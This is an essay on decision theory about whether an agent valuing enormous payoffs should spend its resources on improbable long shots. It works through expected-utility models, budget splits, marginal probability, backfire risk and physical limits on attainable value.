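# Why an agent that values vast payoffs might spend its resources on long shots, and whether it can do so consistently over time

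## The argument and the ideas it uses

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will bring about. The standard method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the highest total. This works well for everyday choices but less well when some outcomes are very improbable and enormously valuable. An agent that follows the method may then give up goods it was certain to get and spend its resources on projects that will almost certainly fail. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether this is a mistake and, if so, where the mistake lies.

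In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson describes a case he calls Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first hands out bednets against malaria and would certainly use the money to prevent one death. The second researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, positronium could one day run human minds living blissful lives, and there is a tiny chance that this donation brings this about. Wilkinson lets the chance be as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. His version has infinitely many lives at stake, but he points out that a large enough finite number would also work.

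The case illustrates three terms used below. The prevented death is a mainline outcome, one that the agent thinks likely and in which its money can buy only ordinary goods. Working positronium minds are a tail outcome, one that is improbable but vastly more valuable than any mainline outcome. The research is a speculative pursuit because it produces value only if a tail outcome occurs.

### The premises

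The argument for funding speculative pursuits runs as follows.

1. For any sure good, and any probability above zero, there is some finite outcome that the agent values so highly that it prefers that chance of the outcome to the sure good.
2. Some routes to outcomes of vast value have probabilities that do not shrink as fast as the payoffs grow.
3. The agent can raise those probabilities by spending resources on the routes.

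Conclusion: the agent should spend most of its resources on the routes.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call the condition in premise 1 recklessness, which is nearly the same as Wilkinson's "fanaticism". The arithmetic shows that "any probability" in premise 1 is stronger than the argument needs and that "raise" in premise 3 is too weak.

### Expected utility

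A utility function is a numerical scale of how good outcomes are for an agent. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay in an online introduction to utilitarianism, has a convenient example. The essay compares a charity that saves one person for certain with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. If each life counts as one unit, the expected utilities are

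- 1 × 1 = 1
- 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10

so an agent that maximises expected utility gives to the second charity, although 99 times out of 100 it will save nobody. A 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people also comes to 10. So does a chance of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people. Nothing in the calculation marks a point at which the chance has become too small to bother with.

An agent that maximises expected value prefers a chance p of an outcome with utility V to a sure good with utility v whenever p × V is greater than v. Beckstead and Thomas use this inequality to show that such an agent is reckless if and only if there is no upper limit on value.

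### How value grows with resources

An agent might care only about how many happy lives there are. If each life takes the same amount of resources to support, twice the resources support twice the lives, so value for this agent grows in proportion to resources. Value also grows this way under totalism, the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the value of all the lives in it. Wilkinson adds that several rival views let value rise without limit. Even an agent that cares about average welfare can be reckless, because one blissful life that lasts long enough will raise the average to any level.

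People often value additional amounts of what they want for themselves less when they already have more. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man. An agent with tastes like these is not necessarily safe from the argument.

A utility curve can keep getting flatter without having a ceiling. *Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell 2023) gives the example of an agent whose utility is the square root of the number of happy lives, so 100 times as many lives gives only ten times the utility. This agent prefers a chance p of N lives to one sure life when p × √N is greater than 1, so N must exceed 1/p². At p = 10⁻²⁶, the prize must be more than 10⁵² lives, whereas an agent whose utility is proportional to the number of lives would need more than 10²⁶. The agent is still reckless, because some finite prize is large enough to make it take the gamble.

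Caution about risk does not help much either. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, an agent transforms probabilities with a "risk function" before multiplying them by utility. A cautious agent might square them, and so treat a chance of 10⁻²⁶ as if it were 10⁻⁵². Beckstead and Thomas point out that the product can still be as large as one likes if utility has no upper limit.

### How high the top has to be

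Utility is unbounded if, for any outcome and any number, some other outcome is that many times better. This is different from infinite utility because, as Goodsell stresses, every outcome can have a finite utility even though no outcome is best. Utility is bounded if it never rises above some fixed limit, however good the outcome.

Discussions of this topic often use a number in Knuth's arrow notation to represent a payoff larger than any physical quantity. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. An outcome with 3^^^3 happy lives contains finitely many lives, but nobody could write the number out because it has far more digits than the known universe has atoms (about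 10⁸⁰).

Suppose one agent's utility rises in proportion to the number of happy lives without limit, while a second agent's rises in the same way up to 3^^^3 lives and then stays constant. The second agent's utility is bounded, so it is not reckless in the strict sense. It will keep one sure life rather than take a chance smaller than 1 in 3^^^3 of any prize, however large. But if Dyson's Wager offers a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 3^^^3 lives, both agents will fund the positronium research. They would do so at any odds that a person could write down in ordinary digits.

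So the argument works even if utility is bounded, as long as the bound is high enough for the probabilities the agent faces. Premise 1 can be weakened to the claim that the best available outcome is worth more than 1/p times the ordinary good at stake, where p is the chance of that outcome that the agent's resources can give it. Only a low bound blocks the argument. For example, an agent whose utility is capped at 1,000 times the value of saving one life will never give up saving a life for certain to take a chance below 1 in 1,000 of any outcome, so it will turn down Dyson's Wager.

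A reply that only solves the mathematical problems of unbounded utility, such as gambles with no finite expected utility, doesn't show that an agent will avoid long shots, because the second agent has none of those problems and still takes long shots.

### Why the odds may not keep pace with the payoffs

Bigger promises are presumably less credible, but the argument fails at premise 2 only if their credibility falls at least as fast as they grow. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, gave a reason to doubt that it does. Solomonoff induction, one standard way of making Occam's razor precise, sets the prior probability of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and each extra bit halves the probability. The program's running time and memory use don't affect the prior, and very short programs can produce very large numbers.

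If a hypothesis on which 3^^^3 lives are at stake takes 1,000 bits to describe, its prior probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹. If adding a fourth arrow takes ten more bits, the probability falls by a factor of about a thousand, but the payoff grows by a far larger factor, from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3 lives.

The result does not depend on the details of Solomonoff's scheme. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered an agent that gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its evidence. The only restriction is that these probabilities have a positive, computable lower bound. He defined a sequence whose nth term is the largest output among the first n programs, and showed that it exceeds any computable function infinitely often. One over the lower bound is computable, so the sequence exceeds that infinitely often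 too. If the agent's utility is computable and unbounded, then for infinitely many hypotheses the probability times the size of the utility is at least 1.

De Blanc's proof strongly supports premise 2. But it concerns the size of utilities, so the hypotheses may describe terrible outcomes as easily as good ones. It also shows only that these hypotheses exist, and an agent that wants to spend money on a route to vast value has to be able to find the route and act on it.

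### What spending can change

Premise 3 is the least secure of the three. Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) contains the most developed proposal for what an agent might do. He imagines a superintelligence, descended from present-day humanity, that uses some of this universe's resources to search for much larger universes. Some of those might be running ours as a simulation, and the superintelligence might get out by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it, or through the simulators' altruism. The larger universe might have room for 3^^^3 human lifetimes.

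There is no evidence that any of this would work, and Wei Dai does not claim there is. He thinks that mistakes are very easy to make here and that no empirical feedback seems possible. He advises getting into a position to work out whether to try to escape, rather than betting on escape now.

The argument depends on how much a given amount of money raises the probability of success. Suppose that a route has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of succeeding without a donation, that a donation which could have saved one life through bednets raises this chance by 10⁻³², and that success would save 10⁴⁰ lives. The donation is then worth 10⁸ lives in expectation. If success would save only 10³⁰ lives, the donation is worth a hundredth of a life and is better spent on bednets, even though the route still has an expected value of one life without it. The argument therefore needs both the route's probability and the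 increase that money buys to keep up with the payoff, and de Blanc's theorem does not address the increase.

The action also has to raise the chance of saving lives by more than it raises the chance of losing them. Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that an action meant to save a vast number of lives might be just as likely to end them, so that the possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky worried that they would not cancel exactly, and with 3^^^3 lives at stake, an imbalance of 10⁻³⁰⁰ is enough to decide what the agent does. He seems right that so small an imbalance would be enough, but the agent still has to know whether it favors saving lives or losing them, and for most actions the agent has very little evidence about that.

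Even if all three premises hold, whether the agent spends most of its resources on long shots also depends on how quickly the added probability of a vast payoff shrinks as it spends more, and on how badly it needs the first few units of ordinary goods.

### Keeping to a plan

So far the agent has made one choice, but an agent with a great deal to spend will choose many times and learn things in between, perhaps including how large the universe is. An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later choice, it still wants to do what it had planned to do there. For example, suppose an agent plans to spend everything on ordinary goods if the universe turns out to be small. It is dynamically consistent in this case if it still wants to do so after learning that the universe is small.

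There is reason to doubt that an agent that values vast payoffs can choose consistently over time. Goodsell describes two independent gambles, both variants of the St Petersburg coin-tossing game, with no upper limit on what they can pay. One pays one unit more than the other in every corresponding outcome, so it is clearly better. But once the agent has taken that gamble and learned the result, it would prefer to swap whatever it won for the other gamble, which is still unresolved.

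### Where the argument comes from

Pascal's wager is the oldest related argument. In the seventeenth century Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternity in heaven is worth more than any finite reward, an argument that depends entirely on the payoff being infinite. Two of the standard responses date from the following century. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that very small probabilities should be treated as zero, and Daniel Bernoulli's remark about ducats pointed towards utility that levels off. Much later the economist Robert Aumann argued that utility must have an upper limit. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises his reasoning that, without a limit, some prize would be large enough for the agent to stake a long and happy life on it, however long the odds.

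The recent debate began with Yudkowsky's October 2007 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, which asked whether a machine built on Solomonoff's principles would pay a stranger who demanded five dollars and threatened to use "magic powers" to kill 3^^^^3 people. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging*, published in *Analysis* in 2009, presents the case as a dialogue in which the mugger insists that his powers are finite and Pascal hands over his wallet. Beckstead and Thomas have since argued that anyone who avoids recklessness must accept either timidity or non-transitive preferences. Wilkinson defends recklessness. He says that few others do, and that even Pascal, Derek Parfit and Alan Hájek mostly accepted it only because expected value theory required it. By contrast, Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, responds to Beckstead and Thomas's paradox by rejecting the need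 to follow decision theory in such cases. He thinks it is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that one can set it aside without being irrational.

A person who has to judge an agent of this kind will need answers to the following questions.

- How much should the agent keep for ordinary goods, and how much should go to long shots?
- Which route to vast value should it back, and when should it investigate before backing any?
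- If every trade in a series looks like an improvement, must it accept them all, even when the series ends in almost certain loss?
- Will it still want to follow its plan once it has learned how large the universe is?
- Can its different values strike a bargain before then that all of them gain from?
- What should it do when expected utility is infinite or undefined?
- Would a ceiling on value solve the problem, and what would the ceiling cost?
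- May it ignore very small probabilities, or does it have good reason to think them smaller still?

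## Working out the split between ordinary goods and long shots

Suppose an agent with one utility function has a budget of 1, which could stand for a donor's $2,000 or for all the matter in a galaxy. It spends a share s on a single speculative pursuit and the remaining 1 − s on ordinary goods. Its best split depends on three things:

- f(x), the utility of the ordinary goods that a share x of the budget buys
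- p(s), the probability that the pursuit succeeds because the agent spent s on it
- V, the utility that success would add

The agent chooses s to make f(1 − s) + V·p(s) as large as possible.

The definition of p(s) includes the word "because", so a pursuit that would have succeeded anyway adds nothing to p(s). Wilkinson stipulates this in Dyson's Wager, where there is a tiny chance that the research succeeds "with (and only with)" the donation. Outside thought experiments, somebody has to estimate how much a donation changes the chance of success.

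### The condition for the best split

Imagine moving a sliver of the budget from ordinary goods to the long shot. The agent loses utility at the rate f'(1 − s), where the prime means "rate of change", and gains it at the rate V·p'(s). It should keep moving slivers for as long as the gain is larger than the loss. If both uses have diminishing returns and the best split lies somewhere in the middle, the two rates are equal there:

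f'(1 − s) = V·p'(s)

In this condition, the payoff multiplies the marginal probability, p'(s), the extra chance of success per extra unit of spending. The total chance of success, p(s), does not appear.

Often no split satisfies the condition. If f and p are both straight lines, the two rates never change, so the whole budget should go to whichever use has the higher rate. If the rates tie, every split is equally good. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes a choice between a charity that would certainly save 1,000 lives and one that, as in Dyson's Wager, offers a tiny chance of saving vastly more, worth 10⁹ lives in expectation. If half a donation did half as much good at either charity, splitting it would save fewer lives in expectation than giving it all to the second.

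Curved returns can also lead to an all-or-nothing split. The agent spends everything on the long shot if the last bit spent there is still worth more than the first bit spent on ordinary goods would be. It spends nothing on the long shot if returns diminish on both sides and the first bit spent there would be worth less than the last bit spent on ordinary goods.

### A worked example

Let f(x) = 100x, so that the whole budget yields 100 units of utility on the mainline. Let p(s) = s/10⁹, so that the whole budget gives a one in a billion chance of success, and let V = 10¹⁵. A unit of budget spent on the long shot then yields 10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁶ units of expected utility, compared with 100 for ordinary goods. The agent therefore spends everything on the long shot, and has a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of getting nothing.

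Now suppose the agent has diminishing returns to ordinary goods, with f(x) = 100·ln x. The rate of return is 100/x, which rises without limit as the agent runs out of ordinary goods, so it will never give them up completely. Setting 100/x equal to 10⁶ gives x = 0.0001. The agent spends 0.01% of its budget on ordinary goods and the other 99.99% on the long shot.

That 0.01% is 20 cents for the donor with $2,000. If the budget doubled and the returns per unit stayed the same, the agent would still keep 0.0001 units, because the two rates are equal at that amount, and it would spend the entire increase on the long shot.

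The result also depends on how much the agent values its first small amounts of ordinary goods. With f(x) = 100·√x, it keeps only 0.00000025% of the budget. With f(x) = 100·ln(1 + x), which looks much like the logarithm above but has a rate of only 100 when x is zero, it keeps nothing. For the agent to keep anything, the first small amounts must be worth more than a million per unit, so diminishing returns alone aren't enough.

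### The break-even ceiling

Suppose a ceiling on utility limits V to 10¹⁰. A unit of budget is then worth 10 if spent on the long shot. The agent with f(x) = 100x spends nothing on the long shot, because a unit spent on ordinary goods is worth 100. The agent with f(x) = 100·ln x spends nothing on it either, because its last unit of ordinary goods is also worth 100.

Both agents break even when V × 10⁻⁹ = 100, or V = 10¹¹. In general, when returns on both sides are constant or diminishing, the break-even ceiling is f'(1)/p'(0). If the ceiling is lower than this, neither agent spends anything on the long shot. If it is higher, the agent with constant returns behaves exactly as it would with no ceiling.

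With logarithmic utility the change is less abrupt. The agent spends a share 10¹¹/V of its budget on ordinary goods, which is half at V = 2 × 10¹¹, a tenth at 10¹² and a hundredth at 10¹³. Ordinary goods get a substantial share only if the ceiling is within a factor of ten or so of break-even. That would take some luck, since the payoffs in these arguments span a much wider range.

A ceiling on value can also lower the value of ordinary goods. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot rule out that past generations lived terribly and hid the evidence. If value has a ceiling and the past was good, the world is already close to it, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. By its own standard, the agent may then do better to choose an action that helps a few people if the past was terrible, which is unlikely, and no one otherwise. In the terms used here,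 f' has fallen, and so has the break-even payoff.

### When extra spending buys less

So far each unit of spending on the long shot has bought the same extra probability. More often, perhaps, the best ideas get funded first and later money buys less. One way to represent this is

p(s) = 5 × 10⁻¹¹ × (1 − e^(−20s))

The first small amount of money still buys probability at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per unit, but the returns drop quickly. A tenth of the budget buys about 86% of the probability that money can buy.

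With f(x) = 100x and V = 10¹⁵, the agent now keeps 54% of its budget for ordinary goods. The table shows this share at other payoffs, alongside the shares in the two earlier versions of the example.

| Payoff V | Constant returns on both sides | Logarithmic ordinary goods, constant returns on the long shot | Constant returns on ordinary goods, fast-diminishing long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
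| 10¹¹ | any share | 100% | 100% |
| 10¹² | 0% | 10% | 88% |
| 10¹³ | 0% | 1% | 77% |
| 10¹⁵ | 0% | 0.01% | 54% |
| 10¹⁸ | 0% | 0.00001% | 19% |
| 10²⁰ | 0% | 0.0000001% | 0% |

Fast-diminishing returns protect ordinary goods much better than diminishing utility does. Each thousandfold increase in V takes only about another 35% of the budget, whereas it would cut the logarithmic agent's ordinary goods by a factor of a thousand. But the protection still ends at a payoff of about 5 × 10¹⁹. For it to last up to a payoff of 3^^^3, the 20 in the formula would have to be replaced by a tower of exponents nearly as tall as the one for 3^^^3.

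Only a hard limit on how much money the pursuit can use preserves spending on ordinary goods at every payoff. If money beyond a tenth of the budget adds exactly nothing to the pursuit's chances, and the agent has nowhere else to bet, it keeps the other nine tenths for them even when V is 3^^^3. But if V = 10¹⁵ and a second pursuit offers more than a 10⁻¹³ chance per unit of budget, the agent would spend the remaining money on that pursuit.

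Diminishing returns can also lead the agent to spend on a long shot when constant returns would not. Suppose p(s) = √s/10⁹, so that the first small amount of money is extremely productive. Even with V limited to 10¹⁰, the agent with f(x) = 100x now spends 0.25% of its budget on the long shot.

Some projects have increasing returns, because a small effort achieves almost nothing and a large one might work. Let p(s) = s²/10⁹, with f(x) = 100x and V = 10¹⁵. Extra spending on the long shot and on ordinary goods adds expected value at the same rate when s = 0.00005, but this is the worst possible split, since the agent has given up some ordinary goods for almost no chance of success. It should spend everything on the long shot. An agent that tried a small amount first and stopped because it gained almost nothing would make the wrong choice.

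### The same model with ordinary numbers

The economist Charles Jones analyzes a similar model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). A representative person divides income between consumption and spending that lowers the chance of extinction from advanced AI. Jones's condition for the optimal split is u'(c) = −δ'(x)·β·V. Here u'(c) is the value of a little more consumption, δ(x) is the extinction risk that remains after spending x, β is a discount for time, and V is the value of the person's remaining life. The term −δ'(x) is the reduction in risk from spending a little more, so it corresponds to p'(s).

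The numbers are far less extreme. The risk is 1% without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of it, with the same exponentially diminishing returns as above. Jones values the life at stake at about 180 years of consumption, before adjusting for the ten years until the danger arrives. With these figures, it is best to spend 15.8% of income on reducing the risk in each of those ten years. Jones treats adding one future generation as tripling the payoff, which raises the best share to 29.5%.

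So an agent that cares a great deal about a large payoff can still keep most of its budget for ordinary goods. With Jones's baseline figures, his condition implies that the payoff would have to be about 12,000 times larger before the agent should spend 90% of its budget on the long shot, and about two million times larger before it should spend 99%. Those multiples are large for economics but small compared with the payoffs in Dyson's Wager or *Pascal's Mugging*.

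More effective spending can lower the best share to spend. In the baseline, spending a full year of national income would eliminate half of the removable risk. If it would eliminate only 20%, the best share drops to 7.2%, because the money does less good. If it would eliminate 80%, the best share also drops, to 12.5%, because less money is enough to eliminate most of the removable risk.

### Mistaking the total chance for the marginal chance

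To value giving to a long shot, the agent should multiply the payoff by only the chance of success that its own money adds. A common mistake is to use the whole chance, including the part that other donors have already paid for. If they have raised the chance to one in a million and V = 10¹⁰, this mistake makes the long shot look a hundred times better than ordinary goods, although the agent's money would do only a tenth as much good there as it would if spent on ordinary goods.

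Averages mislead in the same way. In the fast-diminishing example with V = 10¹⁵, the first small amount of spending is worth a million per unit. Once the agent has spent the right amount, the average is still about 109,000 per unit, but the next small amount is worth only 100 per unit. *Stop asking how good is this to decide between donation*, a post for donors, argues that the effectiveness of the first or the average dollar should not affect where a donor gives. Total value matters to the grantmakers who find and recommend whole projects.

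Estimates of what people would pay to eliminate a danger invite this mistake. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare a future with risky transformative AI to one in which the benefits are certain but cost a fraction of consumption every year forever. They find that even with low estimates of the risk, a planner acting for humanity would give up at least 10% of consumption each year for the second future. They note that actual spending on AI safety is close to zero and conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". They may be right, but the price of eliminating the risk doesn't show this without an estimate of how much risk the next dollar would remove.

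Jones distinguishes what people would pay to remove a risk from what they should spend on reducing it. In his baseline, people would pay 60% of a year's income to be rid of the removable half of the risk. They would pay the same even if the available methods of reducing it were nearly useless, but then they should spend nothing. On his figures, spending should be zero once a full year of national income would eliminate less than about 15% of the removable risk. Summaries can easily lose this distinction. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a forum post that draws on Jones's paper, noticed that the post's account left out "how much AI risk reduction you get per dollar".

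One can usually catch the mistake by redoing the calculation with a donation one tenth the size. If only the cost changes, the calculation contains no marginal probability.

### Leaving out backfire

The model so far assumes that a long shot either succeeds or does nothing. Barrett's example includes the stipulation that no other effects are relevant, and real projects don't come with one. If spending s also brings a probability q(s) of a loss L, the condition becomes

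f'(1 − s) = V·p'(s) − L·q'(s)

If the possible loss in the original example is as large as the possible gain, 10¹⁵, and backfire is half as likely as success, the long shot still has an expected value of 500,000 per unit spent, and the agent still spends everything on it. The agent breaks even between the long shot and ordinary goods only when the chance of backfire reaches 99.99% of the chance of success. If backfire is 10% more likely than success, each unit spent on the long shot produces an expected loss of 100,000.

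A project can do harm on this scale by crowding out others. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, point out that someone more competent might have taken up the project if the agent had not. The loss is then as large as the success would have been. Suppose the agent's budget buys a 10⁻⁹ chance of success, but the agent may displace a group that would have had twice that chance. If displacement is more likely than not, the agent's involvement lowers the overall chance of success, and the expected loss grows with V.

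They also argue that the value of a class of projects depends on its worst members as well as its best. A class can do net harm even if almost every project in it does good. An agent that estimates p'(s) from a list of famous successes will miss this.

An upper bound on utility does not help here, because only a lower bound limits losses. If the payoff V cannot exceed 10¹² but the loss L can be 10¹⁵, a chance of backfire one thousandth as large as the chance of success cancels the expected gain. A calculation that treats wasted money as the long shot's worst outcome makes the error of ignoring backfire.

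### Treating a guess as a measurement

The one-in-a-billion probability in the example is an assumption. For V = 10¹⁵, the break-even marginal probability is 10⁻¹³, so the agent's decision depends on whether it can distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁹ from one of 10⁻¹⁴. For most speculative pursuits, it probably doesn't have enough evidence to do so.

People have little feel for very small probabilities. Wilkinson cites a study in which jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. He uses such findings to argue against trusting the intuition that long shots are absurd. They are equally a reason to distrust an intuitive estimate of 10⁻⁹. Beckstead and Thomas add that when the stakes are vast and tiny differences in probability matter, it is natural to wonder whether the evidence is reliable or someone is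 playing a trick.

Uncertainty about the probability does not by itself favour ordinary goods. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its budget buys a 10⁻⁹ chance of success and a 99% chance that it buys nothing. The average is 10⁻¹¹, still a hundred times the break-even figure. To keep its money for ordinary goods, the agent would need to be more than 99.99% confident that the spending achieves nothing. An expected utility maximiser therefore needs a positive reason to think the average is lower, beyond the fact that the number is a guess.

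The agent can at least find out how much the answer depends on the guess. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other uncertain quantities. The best share of income to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations. Jones chose the ranges for these values, so the percentages reflect his assumptions and aren't measurements either. If the recommendation flips within the range that the evidence allows, the agent doesn't know the right split.

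The payoff is often a guess too. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations of the value of preventing extinction tend to inflate it. The mistakes are treating a reduction in one period's risk as a reduction for all time, ignoring the risks that remain afterwards, and neglecting how populations change. The second can matter a great deal, because if every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, a civilisation that survives this one can expect only about four more, however long the universe lasts. Thorstad thinks the corrections may be large enough to threaten the case for prioritising such work. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* disputes this. In the worked example with constant returns, the V of 10¹⁵ is 10,000 times the break-even value, so a correction changes the agent's decision only if it reduces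 V by at least that factor.

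## Choosing among routes to vast value, and when to investigate first

So far, the payoff V has been chosen to suit each example. Known physics limits V, at least when the payoff consists of lives, because lives require matter, energy and time.

### How much value known physics allows

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people the nearby universe could support. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. One estimate of the computing power that advanced technology could draw from a star is 10⁴² operations per second, and a typical estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁷ or less. At those rates, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated people at once. Each century that it goes unsettled therefore means the loss of about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. Bostrom's more cautious estimate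 counts only biological humans. If 10¹⁰ of them could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³, and the loss would still be over 10¹³ lives per second.

If the supercluster stayed habitable for a billion years, these rates of loss would add up to about 10⁴⁵ simulated lives or 10³⁰ biological ones. The larger total holds only if minds can run on computers and somebody can build the machines. Both totals depend on the assumptions that the lives would be worth living and that a life counts for as much in the far future, or among trillions of others, as it does now.

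A much higher figure comes from the physical limits on computation. Wei Dai has used about 10¹²⁰ operations as the total for our universe. Lloyd derived that number in *Computational capacity of the universe* from a theorem of quantum mechanics, which says that a system's energy limits how many elementary operations it can perform per second. He applied this limit to all the matter within our horizon and multiplied by the age of the universe. His result therefore bounds how much the universe can have computed since the Big Bang, but doesn't directly limit future computation.

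Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated a limit on how much computation a civilisation could do over the whole future. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, most distant matter will move out of reach, and a civilisation can collect only about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules of energy, however long it waits. The accelerating expansion also fills space with faint radiation at a fixed temperature. A computer cannot stay colder than this without constantly using energy, so there is a minimum amount of energy it needs to process each bit. Dividing the total energy by this minimum gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. The number is close to Lloyd's, but it depends on a different assumption, that the acceleration continues for ever. If the acceleration sped up, the limit would be much lower.

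Bostrom's figure for the brain implies that simulating a century-long life (about 3 × 10⁹ seconds) takes roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so 10¹²⁰ operations are enough for about 3 × 10⁹³ lives. If that is the largest possible payoff, Dyson's Wager is a bad bet at odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, because the research is worth less than a millionth of a life in expectation and the bednets are worth one. At odds of 1 in 10⁵⁰, the research is still worth far more than the bednets. The known limits therefore rule out the most extreme long shots but leave many others open.

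### The argument that attainable value is finite

Counting lives doesn't rule out unlimited value in something other than a life. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that nothing could have unlimited value, whatever the agent values. Nobody can ever reach anything that is now more than about 14.5 billion light-years away. A finite region with finite energy can store only a finite amount of information, which they put at about 8 × 10¹²¹ bits for the reachable universe, so the region can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. An agent that ranks finitely many states must have a best one, and the best is a finite number of steps above the worst.

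They extend this to agents who call one thing infinitely better than another. Suppose an agent would not trade a human life for any number of bananas. The matter in the Milky Way would make about 2 × 10⁴³ bananas, so the agent can value a life at that many bananas plus one and still never make the trade.

This reproduces the agent's choices between certain outcomes but not all its choices between gambles. If the agent would also prefer any chance of saving the life, however small, to a single banana, no finite value for the life is high enough to match that preference. Sandberg and Manheim therefore need a smallest probability that matters to decisions, and they admit that arguing for one is "conceptually fraught".

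A finite limit on value can also be too high to rule out long shots. The number of possible states of a store of 8 × 10¹²¹ bits has more than 10¹²¹ digits. If value could rise by one unit with each step up a ranking of those states, 3 × 10⁹³ lives would be negligible compared with the best state. The value of that state would still be far below 3^^^3, since it is less than even 3^^5, a tower of five threes. So payoffs of 3^^^3 are impossible on this argument, but an agent with a strange enough utility function could still face payoffs large enough to justify almost any long shot.

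The argument assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and that the known limits on storing information hold. It also assumes that an agent should care only about what it can cause.

### Why a physical limit does not end the argument

A physical limit caps V only for an agent that is certain of the physics. Sandberg and Manheim say they cannot refute the objection that physics might be wrong, and that any probability of this brings back infinite expected value. They give two reasons to think the probability is low. New theories have usually added to old ones instead of overturning them. New theories have also tended to set stricter limits; relativity and quantum mechanics, for example, rule out things that Newton's mechanics allowed.

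Those are good reasons to be fairly confident in the limits, but they don't justify the kind of confidence the agent would need. Suppose it is 99.9999% sure that the limits hold. Its best long shot would produce 3 × 10⁹³ lives if they hold and 3^^^3 if they fail. The one-in-a-million possibility then accounts for practically all the expected payoff, so the agent will choose its actions by what they would achieve if the limits failed.

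This does not happen to an agent whose utility stops rising at 3 × 10⁹³ lives, because it has nothing to gain from new physics. An agent cannot be certain enough that more lives are impossible, so it needs the limit in its values to be safe from the argument.

In reply, Sandberg and Manheim also question whether an agent should multiply value by probability here at all. One common reason for doing so is that luck evens out over many bets, but nobody can bet repeatedly on which laws of physics are true. This weakens one case for maximising expected utility. But Wilkinson's defence of recklessness doesn't rely on repeated bets, so he can accept the point.

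### Computing with positronium

Positronium, the material in Dyson's Wager, is an electron bound to its antiparticle. Dyson suggested it as a medium for computers in an old, cold universe. In his 1979 scheme for computing forever, a civilisation would hibernate for longer and longer periods while its surroundings cooled. Each operation uses less energy at a lower temperature, so a finite supply could power an unlimited number of operations.

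Dyson's scheme works only if the universe keeps getting colder. If expansion accelerates, the radiation that Krauss and Starkman use in their calculation stops the cooling, and correcting errors at a fixed temperature eventually uses up any finite supply of energy. The scheme needs the ratio of pressure to energy density in whatever dominates the expansion to be above −1/3, but Sandberg and Manheim cite a measured value of −0.98 ± 0.06 for dark energy. The scheme could work only if the measurements were badly wrong or the acceleration permanently stopped, and Sandberg and Manheim think such a universe improbable. The physicist Frank Tipler proposed an alternative for a universe that collapses, but ours doesn't appear to be collapsing.

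Someone would also have to find a way to make positronium computers stable, and the simulated minds would have to matter morally. Wilkinson says it's enough for his purposes if, for all we know, the universe might have the right structure.

That is enough to test a principle, but a real donor also has to ask what difference the money would make. Positronium computers wouldn't be useful for an immensely long time, and anyone still alive then will have had until then to do the research. The donation seems likely to matter only if early results affect whether civilisation survives or what it saves for later. So even if the scheme has a respectable chance of working, donating $2,000 now could raise that chance by close to zero.

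### Making universes in a laboratory

According to a popular theory in cosmology, our universe grew out of a "false vacuum", a high-energy state of empty space that makes space expand very fast. If so, someone might be able to start another universe by making a small bubble of false vacuum. On some assumptions about the energy scale, the bubble would need a mass of only about ten kilograms, although at a density far beyond what present technology can reach.

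Classical physics makes it hard to create a universe in a laboratory. *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* (1987) proves that any spherical bubble that grows past a critical size must have started from a singularity, where the equations of general relativity break down. The proof relies on a condition about energy that nearly all classical theories of matter meet. A bubble that starts without a singularity reaches a maximum size and then collapses.

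Quantum mechanics may offer a way round. *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory* investigates whether a small bubble could "tunnel" into a larger one of the same mass, which would then grow into a new universe. The physicists tried to calculate the probability in two ways and found flaws in one. Decades later, *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (2018) lists among its open problems whether a real particle accelerator could do this and what signs would let anyone recognise a universe made in a laboratory. An agent that took this route might therefore never find out whether it had succeeded.

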